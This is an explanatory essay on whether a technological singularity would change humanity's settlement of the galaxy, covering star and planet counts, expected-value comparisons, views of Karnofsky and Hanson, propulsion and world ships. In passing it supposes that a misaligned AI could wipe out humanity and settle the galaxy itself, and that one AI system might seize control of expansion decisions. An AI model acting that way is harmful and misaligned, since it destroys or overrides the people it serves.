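# Settling the Galaxy With and Without a Technological Singularity

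## The two futures and how their size is compared

Galactic settlement is the hypothetical spread of a civilization to a large share of the stars in its galaxy. A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines improve technology so fast that history breaks from its earlier course. Writers on the long-term future often discuss the two together because machines much smarter than people might design and build starships within decades. But a civilization that lasted long enough could in principle reach the same stars with ordinary human engineering, which raises the question of what difference a singularity would make if humanity would fill the galaxy anyway.

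This section compares two futures. On the slow path, people or their descendants settle the galaxy without superintelligence, over thousands to millions of years. On the fast path, superintelligence comes first and settlement follows soon after.

### The size and age of the galaxy

The Milky Way is a flattish disk about 100,000 light-years across, according to NASA's *What is a light-year?*, or 120,000 according to Scientific American, which puts its centre 26,000 light-years from Earth. A light-year, the distance light travels in a year, is about 9.5 trillion kilometres. The nearest star to the Sun, Proxima Centauri, is 4.25 light-years away, an ordinary distance between stars in this part of the galaxy. *Exoplanets beyond the Conservative Habitable Zone* (Wandel, 2025) uses a count of 350 stars within 33 light-years of the Sun, an average of one star per cube of space about seven and a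 half light-years on a side. A ship travelling at one per cent of the speed of light would take 425 years to reach Proxima and ten million years to cross a disk 100,000 light-years wide.

Ten million years is a short time for a galaxy. Universe Today reports that in 2012 a team under the astronomer Jason Kalirai dated the stars of the Milky Way's inner halo, the sparse cloud around the disk, to 11.5 billion years ago. The online guide *Introduction to the Milky Way* gives an age of about 13.6 billion years for the galaxy as a whole. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that all stars will have stopped shining in about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) years, some 7,000 times the galaxy's present age.

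NASA estimates that the Milky Way has 100 to 400 billion stars. Jos de Bruijne, who works on the European Space Agency's star-mapping mission Gaia, gave the same range to Howell (2022), in *How many stars are in the Milky Way?* He explained that the range is so wide because most stars are red dwarfs, which are small and dim, and astronomers must extrapolate the number of the faintest ones. Double stars also make counting harder. Gaia's newest catalogue, which ESA's *Gaia unveils two-billion-star map of our galaxy and beyond* announced in December 2026, covers at most two per cent of the total.

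Recent work favours lower estimates of the number of stars in the galaxy. *The Milky Way is a less massive galaxy* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the mass of the galaxy's stars at 26 billion Suns, about half of earlier estimates, with 20 billion of that in living stars and the rest in burnt-out remnants. Its model contains no star lighter than a tenth of the Sun, which limits the number of living stars to 200 billion, and the total should be lower because many stars are much heavier than that minimum. The University of Arizona's *How Many Stars Are in The Milky Way?* (2025) gives about 100 billion, a sensible round figure for the calculations that follow.

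### Where "billions of planets" comes from

Baum and colleagues used a 2013 study's estimate that 22% of Sun-like stars have Earth-like planets, and concluded that the galaxy holds "billions to tens of billions" of planets that humans could colonize. In this literature, "Earth-like" means only that a planet is roughly the size of Earth and orbits in the habitable zone, the range of distances from a star where water could stay liquid on the surface under an atmosphere like Earth's. Nobody has shown that these planets have water or air. Fernandes, Johnson and colleagues explain in *Are We There Yet?* (2025) that the 2013 study also defined the zone generously, including planets that receive between a quarter and four times as much light as Earth. In the solar system, that range would include both Venus and Mars.

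A more recent estimate is lower, but not drastically. In *Modeling the Impact of Unresolved Stellar Companions on Detection Sensitivity*, Bergsten, Ciardi and colleagues (2026) reworked data from Kepler, the NASA space telescope behind most such figures. Kepler recorded the brightness of more than 150,000 stars so that astronomers could look for transits, the slight dimming when a planet crosses the face of its star. Bergsten and colleagues photographed 198 of the Sun-like stars at high resolution and found that a fifth had a neighbouring star too close for Kepler to separate. The neighbour's light makes a transit look shallower, so Kepler would have missed more small planets than astronomers had assumed. Correcting for this raises the model's estimate from 8.4% to between 9.9 and 12.3% for a strictly drawn habitable zone, and from 13.3% to between 15.7 and 19.4% for a looser one.

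Nobody knows those figures to that many decimal places. Bergsten and colleagues fitted their model to planets that orbit in 2 to 100 days, then extended it to orbits of a year or two, where the habitable zones of Sun-like stars lie. Every group that uses Kepler data has to extrapolate in a similar way, and Bryson, Kunimoto and colleagues (2025) explain the reasons in *Why Estimating η⊕ is Difficult*. The Kepler team required three transits to count a planet, and the telescope watched its original field for 1,420 days, so no planet with a year longer than 710 days could qualify. Most Sun-like stars turned out to flicker more than the Sun does, so the mission needed to run longer, but a second pointing wheel failed in 2013 and ended observations of the original field. Heat-related faults in the instrument also recurred with the spacecraft's 372.5-day orbit and mimicked planets with a year about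 as long as Earth's.

Published estimates therefore differ by more than a factor of ten. Fernandes and colleagues point out that adding or removing a single planet candidate can change the estimate by a factor of two or three, and that lowering the minimum planet size from 0.75 to 0.5 Earth radii more than doubled the estimate in one analysis. The Kepler team's final estimate, from 2021, was 0.37 to 0.60 planets per Sun-like star in the strict zone and 0.58 to 0.88 in the loose one. These figures are several times that of Bergsten and colleagues, partly because the Kepler team counted smaller planets.

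Wandel estimates that 7% of stars are like the Sun (type G), 13% are the somewhat cooler and dimmer K type, and 72% are red dwarfs. If the first two groups count as Sun-like, 100 billion stars include 20 billion of them. A rate of 10% then gives two billion planets, and the Kepler team's strict range gives seven to twelve billion. Red dwarfs could add more. Extrapolating from the Kepler team's result, Wandel estimates 0.65 habitable-zone planets per star across G, K and red dwarf stars together, most of them around red dwarfs. However, *TESS Planet Occurrence Rates Reveal the Disappearance of the Radius Valley* (2026) finds that at most about one in three of the smaller red dwarfs has a rocky planet in its habitable zone, and the survey behind that limit found none. Planets there may also lose their air and water to the violent outbursts of young red dwarfs. An estimate of billions of planets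 with the right size and sunlight therefore looks reasonably safe, but reaching tens of billions probably requires counting those around red dwarfs.

For both paths, the number of stars is a safer starting point than the number of planets, because settlers might not need planets. If they lived in artificial habitats, or as minds running on computers, they would need a star's light and some raw material. Baum and colleagues remark that a digital civilization would have even more room to grow.

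### Three things called "singularity"

A superintelligence is an artificial system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that such a machine could design even better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that creating greater-than-human intelligence would end the human era, and that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

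The word "singularity" has since come to refer to machines smarter than people, to very fast growth, and to a break in history. It helps to keep these apart, because each could happen without the others. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad argues for scepticism and divides any singularity hypothesis into a quantity (usually machine intelligence), a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that this growth will cause a discontinuity in human history.

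Machines could surpass people at every intellectual task and still change the world gradually, if power stations, factories and laws took decades to catch up. Growth can also be very fast and then fade. Thorstad's example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. The rise was so steep that in a well-known 1960 model it reached infinity by 2026, but the United Nations projection he cites levels off near 11 billion. A break in history might also come from something other than AI. Baum and colleagues list two candidates, manufacturing with atomic precision and biotechnology that remakes the human body. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived, he also described it as part of a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which fits fast growth more than a break.

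Fast growth mainly affects how soon the first ships leave to settle the galaxy. Machines smarter than people could also affect who decides where the ships go and what they carry, and whether anyone survives to launch them.

### Four kinds of trajectory

Baum and colleagues sort the possible futures of civilization into four classes:

- **Status quo:** civilization continues in something like its present form.
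- **Catastrophe:** one or more events do it serious harm. Survivors might lose farming or industry, and the paper tentatively judges that industry, once lost, is about as likely to stay lost as to return.
- **Technological transformation:** radical breakthroughs put civilization on a fundamentally different course. A singularity belongs here.
- **Astronomical:** civilization expands beyond Earth into the reachable parts of the cosmos.

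They doubt that the status quo can last. The Sun will grow hotter and eventually make Earth uninhabitable, and they expect civilization to either end in catastrophe or expand dramatically long before then.

The classes overlap, since technological transformation and astronomical expansion can happen together or separately. Transformation without expansion would leave an advanced civilization on one planet. It might include minds that run on computers and experience thousands of years in a few calendar years, but it would still die with Earth, at roughly the same time as a status quo civilization that had survived that long. The slow path is expansion without superintelligence, in which colonies grow and then launch colonies of their own. The fast path is expansion after superintelligence. It does not automatically win the comparison, because a transformation can also end in catastrophe if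 the new machines or weapons destroy the people who built them.

### Expected size

Neither path is certain to reach the stars, so a fair comparison has to weigh how large each future would be against how likely it is. The standard tool is expected value. Suppose a lottery ticket has one chance in ten of paying 50 dollars and otherwise pays nothing. Its expected value is 5 dollars, the average payout over a great many such tickets, though no single ticket ever pays 5 dollars. The expected size of the future is the same kind of average: the number of future lives in each possible outcome, multiplied by that outcome's probability and added up. A rough version of it is a product of four factors:

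expected size = chance of surviving to expand × stars reached × lives per star per century × centuries

The chance of surviving to expand is the chance that no existential catastrophe happens first. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. "Centuries" is the average time a settled star stays inhabited, so a disaster after settlement reduces it.

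Some invented round numbers show the effect of each factor. In the base case, the slow path has an even chance of success, reaches a billion stars, and supports 10 billion lives per star per century (about what Earth produces at its present population) for a million centuries. The other rows change one factor at a time.

| Future | Chance of surviving | Stars | Lives per star per century | Centuries | Expected size |
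|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow path | 1/2 | 1 billion | 10 billion | 1,000,000 | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Fast path, starting 100,000 years sooner | 1/2 | 1 billion | 10 billion | 1,001,000 | 5.005 × 10²⁴ |
| The same, with half the chance of surviving | 1/4 | 1 billion | 10 billion | 1,001,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| The same again, with ten times the lives | 1/4 | 1 billion | 100 billion | 1,001,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |

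With these numbers, a head start of 100,000 years adds 0.1 per cent to the expected total. Halving the odds of survival halves the expected total, but a tenfold rise in the lives each star supports more than makes up for that loss. Different inputs would change the total enormously, but because it is a product, multiplying or dividing any factor changes it in the same proportion. A singularity therefore matters most through whichever factor it multiplies or divides the most.

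The formula leaves out futures in which nobody leaves Earth, but this makes little difference. Ten billion lives a century for a billion years come to 10¹⁷ lives, tens of millions of times fewer than the slow path in the table. Treating the factors as independent is a more serious simplification, because a technology that lets a star support more people may also lower the chance of surviving to reach it. Each path therefore needs its own four numbers, estimated together.

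The size of a future also differs from its value. Baum and colleagues point out that what matters in some ethical theories is total wellbeing, in others average wellbeing or that of the worst off, and in others only that humanity survives and flourishes, whatever its numbers. If most lives in a settled galaxy were miserable, a larger future would be worse on the total view.

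## Why settlement of the galaxy is treated as the default

Comparing the slow and fast paths only makes sense if a civilization that could settle the galaxy is reasonably likely to do it. Many writers treat settlement as the default, the future to expect unless something prevents it. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, makes the case by sorting opinion into three views. He argues that every opinion on the question, including the cautious ones, commits its holder to believing something extraordinary. He does not claim that filling the galaxy would be good, and thinks it is hard to be confident either way.

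### Three views on one timeline

Karnofsky's view is a version of the fast path. He sees a good chance that advanced AI will cause a "productivity explosion" by 2100, which could quickly bring technology close to its limits. Spacecraft could then travel to other stars, mine materials there, and build robots, computers and long-lasting settlements that run on starlight. The settlers could be people or their "digital descendants", minds running on computers.

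People who hold what Karnofsky calls the "conservative" view agree that humanity will settle the galaxy, but expect it to happen later than he does. They think AI has deeper limits than he supposes and that expansion is perhaps 500 years away, about as long as has passed since the Scientific Revolution began. Karnofsky then considers a delay of 100,000 years, in which progress stalls and many civilizations fall and rise before one gains the ability to leave Earth.

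Karnofsky plots both views on a timeline of the galaxy that ends when expansion is complete. He allows about 1.4 billion years for the expansion, based on the speed of a fast existing spacecraft, and expects this to be a massive overestimate. Together with the nearly 14 billion years already past, this makes a timeline of about 15 billion years. On a chart 1,500 pixels wide, each pixel would represent ten million years, so a delay of 100,000 years would take up a hundredth of a pixel. Karnofsky is therefore right that his view and the conservative one look the same on the chart. But the chart shows only dates, and two futures that look identical on it can differ in how likely civilization is to survive the delay and in who settles the galaxy.

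The "skeptical" view is that neither humanity nor anything descended from it will ever spread through the galaxy. Karnofsky lists many ways this could turn out to be true. Space travel, or building on other worlds, might be effectively impossible. People might not want to expand, or opponents might block it. Settlements might not last. Humanity might destroy itself, aliens might fill the galaxy first or already be hiding in it, or the world might be a simulation. He puts the combined probability of these possibilities above 50 per cent, though he would "feel very weird" calling the skeptical view overwhelmingly likely.

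He argues that self-destruction would fit the skeptical view only if it left no intelligent machines behind. A misaligned AI, one with goals that humanity would reject, could wipe people out and still build its own technology and settle the galaxy.

"Default" therefore means the expected course of a civilization that survives and keeps its technical abilities, not a confident forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that the skeptical possibilities add up to 55 per cent, and that 25 of those points are for disasters that leave nobody behind, human or machine. The overall chance of settlement is then 45 per cent, but among the futures with survivors it is 45 in 75, or 60 per cent. Karnofsky gives no such breakdown.

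### Why the present cannot simply continue

Part of the case for settlement comes from ruling out the obvious alternative, a future much like today. Baum and colleagues point out that farming and industry have already transformed civilization, and that major extinctions recur in Earth's history. They admit they may be underestimating how durable the present order is, but they think overestimating it is at least as easy, because everyone who judges that order lives inside it.

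Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, makes a similar argument from economic growth. If the world economy grew by 2 per cent a year after inflation, which is less than its current rate, it would double about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be 1.02⁸²⁰⁰, or roughly 3 × 10⁷⁰, times its present size. Even on a high estimate of its mass, the galaxy has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and no ship could travel beyond it in that time without going faster than light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes an earlier calculation by the economist Robin Hanson that an economy doubling every 15 years would grow by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ in ten thousand years.

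Some readers objected that an economy can become more valuable without using more material. Karnofsky replies with an extravagant example in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as a year of world output, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person who feels that good for every second of a year. Growth of 2 per cent would reach that total value in about 9,000 years. He concedes that this does not prove such growth impossible, but he sees no reason to expect a trend a couple of centuries old to last that long.

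He concludes that growth will stagnate, explode or collapse. None of these outcomes is the same as settling the galaxy, and a stagnant economy could stay on Earth. Settling the galaxy would not sustain growth for long either. The galaxy has about 10¹³ times as many atoms as the Solar System, but an economy growing at 2 per cent a year multiplies by 10¹³ in about 1,500 years. The calculation is good evidence that the present trend will end, but weak evidence about where civilization will go afterwards. The warming Sun is a better reason to expect civilization to leave the Solar System, although colonies on Mars or Jupiter's moons might be refuge enough for a time.

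### How confident a doubter has to be

In *How many lives does the future hold?*, Newberry (2021) argues that it would be overconfident to rule out settling the galaxy. He builds the case in stages, starting with the Solar System. Uncrewed craft have already reached many parts of it, space agencies and companies have seriously considered settling Mars, and no known law of physics forbids going further. Anyone who claims that people could never fill the Solar System needs strong evidence that it will stay out of reach for millennia.

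The next stage is expansion to other stars. The two Voyager probes, launched in the 1970s, have left the Solar System, and current technology allows stronger propulsion than theirs. Newberry reasons that a civilization able to settle one planetary system could probably settle others if it could reach them.

Karnofsky similarly argues that a flat "no way" requires great confidence that technology will never allow settlement, that distant descendants will choose against it, or that humanity will go extinct first. This is a strong argument against putting the chance of settlement at one in a billion, but a weak one against putting it at one in ten. Newberry claims only that the chance is not negligible. That is enough for his purpose, since even a small chance of an enormous future adds a great deal to the expected number of lives, but it does not make settlement the most likely outcome. A town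 that can sustain itself outside the Solar System is also much harder to build than a probe that can leave it.

### Why a few willing groups might be enough

Hanson (1998) argues in *The Great Filter* that the galaxy could be settled even though most people may never want to leave, because life spreads into a new ecological niche when a few individuals try it. For example, when Imperial China closed itself to exploration for a time, competing peoples, including Europeans, filled the gap. Hanson adds that even descendants who spent their lives in virtual reality would probably want more matter and energy for their computers, and would want to spread out in case of a local disaster.

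If 1,000 groups could each launch a ship, and each independently had only a 1 per cent chance of ever wanting to, the chance that nobody goes would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If a single authority with the same reluctance decided for all of them, that chance would be 99 per cent. Hanson accepts that the argument depends on independent decisions, and he expects expansion as long as society stays competitive enough for many of its members to act on their own views.

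*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) extends the idea to colonies that are already spreading. In its model, colonists land at a star, build up resources, and launch "seeds" towards other stars, which belong to whoever arrives first. If a few colonies move on sooner or faster than the rest, their descendants, if they survive, pull ahead and become the new frontier. Eventually everyone at the leading edge is travelling at the highest average speed they can sustain, even if the founders preferred a leisurely pace. This requires that colonists' values vary, that colonies are free to act on them, and that nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed stars.

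Two of Hanson's results suggest that the galaxy might not fill quickly. Under some conditions, colonists with the values that win at the frontier do best to wait until growth at home has slowed before they launch, so the main wave of departures might come after an economic boom. He also finds that very few colonists remain far behind the frontier, where large resources lie unused. A settlement front could therefore cross the whole galaxy and leave far fewer inhabited stars than it had reached.

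The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, whom Hanson quotes, expected selection to favour staying put. They argued that violent, territorial civilizations would not last long after inventing weapons able to destroy them, so those that lived long enough to colonize would be the least inclined to "aggressive galactic imperialism". But this selection would act mostly before the first ships leave, while the selection Hanson describes acts afterwards. Peaceful founders could still have restless descendants, who would reach new stars first.

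### Objections that mainly concern the slow path

Living in space may be too hard. The cartoonist Zach Weinersmith and the biologist Kelly Weinersmith planned *A City on Mars* as an enthusiastic book about settling space, but changed their minds about two years into the research. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Zach Weinersmith said that a Mars settlement able to survive without Earth would need around a million people, and perhaps many times more. It would also need goods such as advanced microchips, which take a global economy of billions of people to make. Chips weigh so little that settlers would always find it easier to import them, so they would have little reason to become self-sufficient. He thinks Mars would be a worse refuge from disaster than Antarctica, a hole in the ground or a city under the sea.

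But his objection is mostly about timing. Reason's review of the book sums up its answer to whether people can settle space as "not any time soon", and Weinersmith grants that things could look very different in 10,000 years. That fits Karnofsky's conservative view. Settlement advocates dispute the advice to wait. The National Space Society's *Critique of A City on Mars* accepts that the challenges are large but mocks the idea of waiting for more powerful technology. A singularity would supply that technology early.

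The astrophysicist and journalist Adam Becker goes further in *Um, Yeah, We're Not Colonizing Mars*, a summary of his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. He notes that Mars has low gravity, high radiation, poisonous soil and no breathable air. Mammals survived the asteroid strike that killed the dinosaurs, but none could survive unprotected on Mars today. He considers the stars too far apart to reach and sees little reason to leave the Solar System. He also rejects the fast path because he dismisses predictions of superintelligence, although the AI advances of 2026 have weakened that part of his case.

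The problems Becker describes on Mars are serious for human bodies, but they would affect machines much less, since machines do not breathe and can be switched off during a long journey. They would also affect people living in artificial habitats away from planets less. Newberry thinks such habitats would take less energy to build than settlements on a planet's surface, while Becker calls large space stations "staggeringly difficult" to build. If Becker is right, the slow path may have to wait until people can change their bodies or send machines instead.

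Even a civilization that could live in space might lose interest in spreading. In *Expanding Advanced Civilizations in the Universe* (2005), Gros noted that birth rates had fallen dramatically in industrial countries, which casts doubt on the old idea that people have an innate drive to multiply and expand. Founding one colony around another star might take 1,000 to 100,000 years, and human societies have often changed their character within a few thousand years. Colonies also might not share their founders' ambitions.

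Gros describes this with two equations, one for expanding civilizations and one for stagnant ones, and counts each colony as a civilization of its own. Expanding colonies found new ones, lose interest or die out. Stagnant colonies regain interest or die out. Leaving aside civilizations that arise independently, his equations imply that expansion fades away when:

net growth rate while expanding < rate of losing interest × chance that a stagnant colony dies before regaining interest

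Suppose an expanding colony adds one new colony every 10,000 years, after allowing for deaths, and loses interest in expanding after 5,000 years on average. Expansion then fades only if more than half of stagnant colonies die before they regain interest. If stagnant colonies never died, expansion would continue no matter how rarely they regained interest.

Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, found much the same in a simulation. He began with an earlier model in which colonies that refuse to expand can form a shell around the others and trap them. When he gave each colony a 1 per cent chance per time step of changing its attitude, the shell broke, and with any chance above zero, colonies eventually filled the whole region. In a version where colonies also died, however, the civilization could die out before filling the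 region if colony lifetimes were too short. Fading interest therefore threatens settlement mainly when colonies also die at a high rate.

It is also less of a threat to the fast path. Self-copying probes, which build copies of themselves from material at their destination, could carry on after their makers had lost interest or died, and human birth rates would not limit them. A slow-path civilization might build such probes too, but it would have to stay interested long enough to develop them without superintelligence.

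A related worry is that growth destroys the societies that depend on it. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, argue that exponential growth in the use of Earth's resources must end because the planet is finite and receives sunlight at a constant rate. Civilization will either slow its growth or collapse, as many believe Easter Island's population did after using up its resources. They also point to societies that do not expand exponentially, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert. As *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) puts their case, people who expect endless expansion have mistaken a history of colonial conquest for human history as a whole.

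Wiley replies that the expansionist societies, not the !Kung San, took over most of the Earth. He also thinks a collapse would not spread easily between stars, because so few people could make the journey. Easter Island's collapse did not bring down the other Polynesian islands. Such isolation would protect existing colonies, but it would not help if Earth collapsed before launching any.

Haqq-Misra and Baum think that a sustainable, slower-growing humanity could still colonize the galaxy. Baum and colleagues give a geometric reason to expect slower growth anyway. If settlers make full use of each region and their frontier moves at a constant speed, the settled volume grows with the cube of time, and an exponentially growing population would eventually outrun it. Wiley calculates that if the population grew by 1 per cent a year and the frontier moved at 5 per cent of the speed of light, overcrowding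 would catch up with the settlers after about 7,000 years, when they had gone only 15 light-years. The population would therefore have to level off even with emigration, and falling birth rates may help a slow-path civilization last long enough to leave.

A singularity would not remove these limits. Karnofsky estimates that an economy doubling every year would reach the limits set by the galaxy's atoms within about 250 years. The advantage of a singularity is that ships could leave before shortages on Earth had caused centuries of damage.

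### Objections that apply to both paths

A superintelligence would have to obey the same physics as everyone else. If no machine could survive the journey between stars, or if every settlement failed within a few thousand years, neither path would lead to a settled galaxy. Nobody has shown that either is true. Extinction would also end both paths if it left no intelligent machines behind, although the slow path would be exposed to that danger for longer. Aliens able to keep newcomers out would also block both paths, though nobody has seen any sign of them.

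A lasting decision not to go could also prevent settlement on either path. Governments might have good reason to make one, since a colony several light-years away would be almost impossible to govern and might become a rival. Hanson's answer that somebody will go anyway assumes that someone is free to leave. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) writes that our descendants' behaviour will depend on how strongly they coordinate "during a crucial era".

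On the slow path, many governments would have to maintain a ban for thousands of years, and if societies lose interest in expansion as easily as Gros suggests, they could lose interest in a ban too. On the fast path, one government or AI system might gain enough control to enforce a ban indefinitely, or to send out ships that most people never wanted.

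## How the galaxy could be settled without superintelligence

After nearly 50 years of flight, Voyager 1 is 172 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. Proxima Centauri is about 1,600 times as far away as Voyager 1. Bailer-Jones calculates in *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* (2026) that a ship would have to travel at 8.5 per cent of the speed of light, about 1,500 times as fast as Voyager 1, to get there in 50 years. Settlers could take much longer if they or their descendants can survive the trip. The engineering problems are still large, but *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence* (2026) treats 1 per cent of light speed as plausible for an old civilization, and quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson's view that interstellar travel is "a problem of motivation and not of physics".

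### Rockets and sails

A rocket gains speed by throwing propellant backwards:

change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

Because of the logarithm, extra fuel helps less and less. Hydrogen burned with oxygen leaves the engine at 4.5 km/s, about the best any chemical fuel can do. A rocket that was 99 per cent propellant would gain only 21 km/s and take about 60,000 years to reach Proxima. Settlers, unlike a scientific probe, also have to stop when they arrive. That requires the same change in speed again, which squares the mass ratio, from 100 to 10,000.

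Nuclear reactions release about ten million times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, but it is difficult to turn that energy into fast exhaust. In the 1960s the American NERVA programme tested engines that heated hydrogen in a reactor. The engine would melt if the gas got much hotter than 3,000 K, which limited the exhaust speed to about 10 km/s. A fission-fragment rocket would use the pieces of split atoms as exhaust. Its fuel is a fine dust, so that the fragments can escape, and a magnetic field directs them backwards at 1.7 per cent of light speed. Bailer-Jones estimates, optimistically, that such a rocket could reach Proxima in about a thousand years. Its main problem is weak thrust, because so little material leaves the engine each second.

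Project Orion, which NASA studied in the 1960s, would have set off small fission bombs behind a ship and absorbed the push with a thick plate. Engineers tested the idea with conventional explosives before the nuclear test ban treaty led to the project's cancellation.

The nearest real programme today is SR-1 Freedom, an uncrewed craft whose reactor will generate electricity to ionize a gas and produce thrust. In October, NASA (2026) was still working towards a 2028 launch, and in November NASA (2026) completed a major design review. According to *MIT Technology Review Reports NASA Plans Nuclear-Powered Mars Spacecraft by 2028* (2026), the craft will fly to Mars with a reactor of at least 20 kilowatts. The fission-fragment design calls for a gigawatt, 50,000 times that minimum. The United States has dropped several nuclear propulsion programmes over the past 75 years, most recently DRACO in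 2025, because of high costs and the difficulty of testing safely on the ground.

Fusion is the better prospect for heavy cargo. In the 1970s the British Interplanetary Society, a group of spaceflight enthusiasts, designed a two-stage fusion rocket called Daedalus. It would ignite 250 fuel pellets a second for four years. The rocket would weigh over 50,000 tonnes, almost all of it fuel, and carry 450 tonnes past Barnard's Star, six light-years away, at 12 per cent of light speed. To stop there, it would have to save half of its change in speed for braking, so it would cruise at about 6 per cent.

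The main unsolved problem is ignition. In 2022, the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, first got more energy out of a fusion pellet than its laser delivered. It fires at one or two pellets a day, and laser fusion has yielded only about one ten-thousandth of the energy per pellet that Daedalus would need. Daedalus would also burn helium-3, which is very rare on Earth, though miners might extract it from the surface of the Moon.

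A light sail is a thin, reflective sheet pushed by a laser near Earth, so it needs no engine on board. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) cites the Breakthrough Starshot proposal, in which very small probes would travel at up to 20 per cent of light speed. Bailer-Jones calculates that to reach even 8.5 per cent, a ten-gram sail would have to receive 11 gigawatt-hours of energy within minutes, before the beam spreads too widely. That would take a laser of roughly 100 gigawatts and a telescope array about a kilometre across, while today's most powerful long-running lasers produce about one megawatt. No existing material is light, reflective and heat-resistant enough, although *Photonic Lightsails* (Lin, de Sterke and colleagues, 2025) reviews finely structured materials that perform much better than plain reflectors. The worse problem for settlers is that such a sail carries only a few grams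 and cannot brake, so it could scout a star system but not deliver a colony.

All these craft would also have to survive collisions with dust. Simulations suggest that a centimetre of graphite or quartz would stop all but the largest grains at 5 to 10 per cent of light speed, though the journey would wear away much of the shield. Settlers would have good reason to travel slowly, because a grain hits with a hundredth of the energy at 1 per cent of light speed that it has at 10 per cent. Heavy ships might brake by dragging a magnetic field through the thin gas between the stars.

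### People on board, awake or frozen

The traditional proposal for a journey of several centuries is a ship on which people live, raise children and die. *World ships* (Hein, Smith and colleagues, 2020) examines the largest kind, with populations of around 100,000 and cruising speeds of 0.5 to 1 per cent of light speed. One design would weigh 10 million tonnes and carry another 50 million tonnes of propellant, a thousand times as much as Daedalus would carry.

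The passengers would have to grow their food, since vitamins in dried stores break down. One study estimated that 500 people on a mixed diet would need 0.45 square kilometres of land, with most crops grown in mist instead of soil. At that rate, 100,000 people would need 90 square kilometres. The air and water would also have to last, and nobody has kept a closed system running for anywhere near the length of such a voyage. Eight people lived in Biosphere 2, a sealed complex in Arizona, for two years from 1991, but oxygen fell so low that the operators had to pump more in.

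Estimates of the minimum population differ more than a hundredfold, even between earlier studies by two of the paper's coauthors. Cameron Smith, an anthropologist, recommended 14,000 to 44,000 people, so that at least 10,000 would arrive even after a catastrophe on the way. Frédéric Marin, an astrophysicist, simulated each passenger's life and found that 98 people could be enough for a voyage of more than 6,000 years, if they adjusted their rules about who has children with whom. In an earlier simulation without such adjustments, a crew of 150 became inbred and shrank to about 50 within 200 years. Marin called 98 a lower limit because the simulation left out mutation and genetic drift, the random loss of gene variants in small groups.

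Hein and colleagues propose a population of about 4,000, divided into villages of 500 to 1,000 people that could quarantine themselves from one another. That total seems sensible for genetic health. No one knows how many people it takes to preserve the skills of an industrial civilization, and the number could be much larger.

World ships would also be extremely expensive. Hein and colleagues cite estimates that the world could afford one between 2300 and 3000, if growth continued at about 2 per cent a year and industry spread across the Solar System. They suspect that a cheaper way of sending people would exist by then.

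One candidate is a sleeper ship, whose passengers hibernate. This would save space and food, but as of 2020 the longest suspension achieved lasted less than an hour. An embryo ship would save much more. Clinics already keep human embryos frozen for decades. If the equipment fitted into Daedalus's 450-tonne payload, a ship cruising at 6 per cent of light speed could reach Proxima in about 70 years. But no artificial womb has carried even an animal from embryo to birth, radiation might damage the embryos on the way, and machines would have to bring up the first generation. Hein and colleagues rank the embryo ship as the most mature of the options they compare, which seems generous. They also rank it last for passing on knowledge, since no adult would be there to teach.

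### The speed of the settlement front

To settle a galaxy, colonies have to launch ships of their own. The settlement front, the moving boundary between settled and unsettled stars, then advances at this speed:

front speed = hop length ÷ (travel time + pause before the next launch)

Suppose each voyage covers 10 light-years at 1 per cent of light speed, which takes 1,000 years, and each new colony needs another 1,000 years before it can launch its own ships. The frontier then advances 10 light-years every 2,000 years, or 0.5 per cent of light speed. The far edge of the galaxy's disk is about 75,000 light-years from Earth, so settlers would reach it in about 15 million years.

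| Ship speed (share of light speed) | Pause (years) | Front speed (share of light speed) | Time to the far edge (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.5% | 15 million |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.9% | 8 million |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.09% | 83 million |
| 10% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 76 million |
| 0.006% (Voyager 1) | 1,000 | 0.006% | 1.3 billion |

Making ships ten times as fast cuts the settlement time by less than half, because the pause while each colony grows then takes up most of it. With a pause of 10,000 years, faster ships save less than a tenth of the time. Settlement without superintelligence therefore depends much more on how quickly colonies grow than on how fast ships travel.

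The time in the Voyager row is close to the 1.4 billion years that Karnofsky allowed. At Voyager's speed each hop takes about 176,000 years, so the pauses between hops add little to the total. Ships travelling at 1 per cent of light speed would settle the galaxy about 90 times faster, even with the pauses, so Karnofsky was right to expect his figure to be far too high.

The simple formula slightly overestimates how fast settlement spreads, because it assumes that stars lie in a line, ten light-years apart. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) derives a version for targets scattered at random within range. With the same inputs, settlement spreads at 0.42 per cent of light speed and reaches the far edge of the galaxy in 18 million years.

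Earlier estimates ranged much more widely. In 1978 Eric Jones simulated migration driven by population growth and found that the settlement front moved at 6 per cent of the ships' speed. Newman and Sagan modelled settlement as diffusion and concluded in 1981 that a civilization without population growth might need 10 billion years to spread across the galaxy. Geoffrey Landis later used percolation theory, which describes how liquids seep through porous rock, and showed that colonies that permanently stop launching ships can surround large regions and leave them empty. Nearly all of these models treated the stars as stationary.

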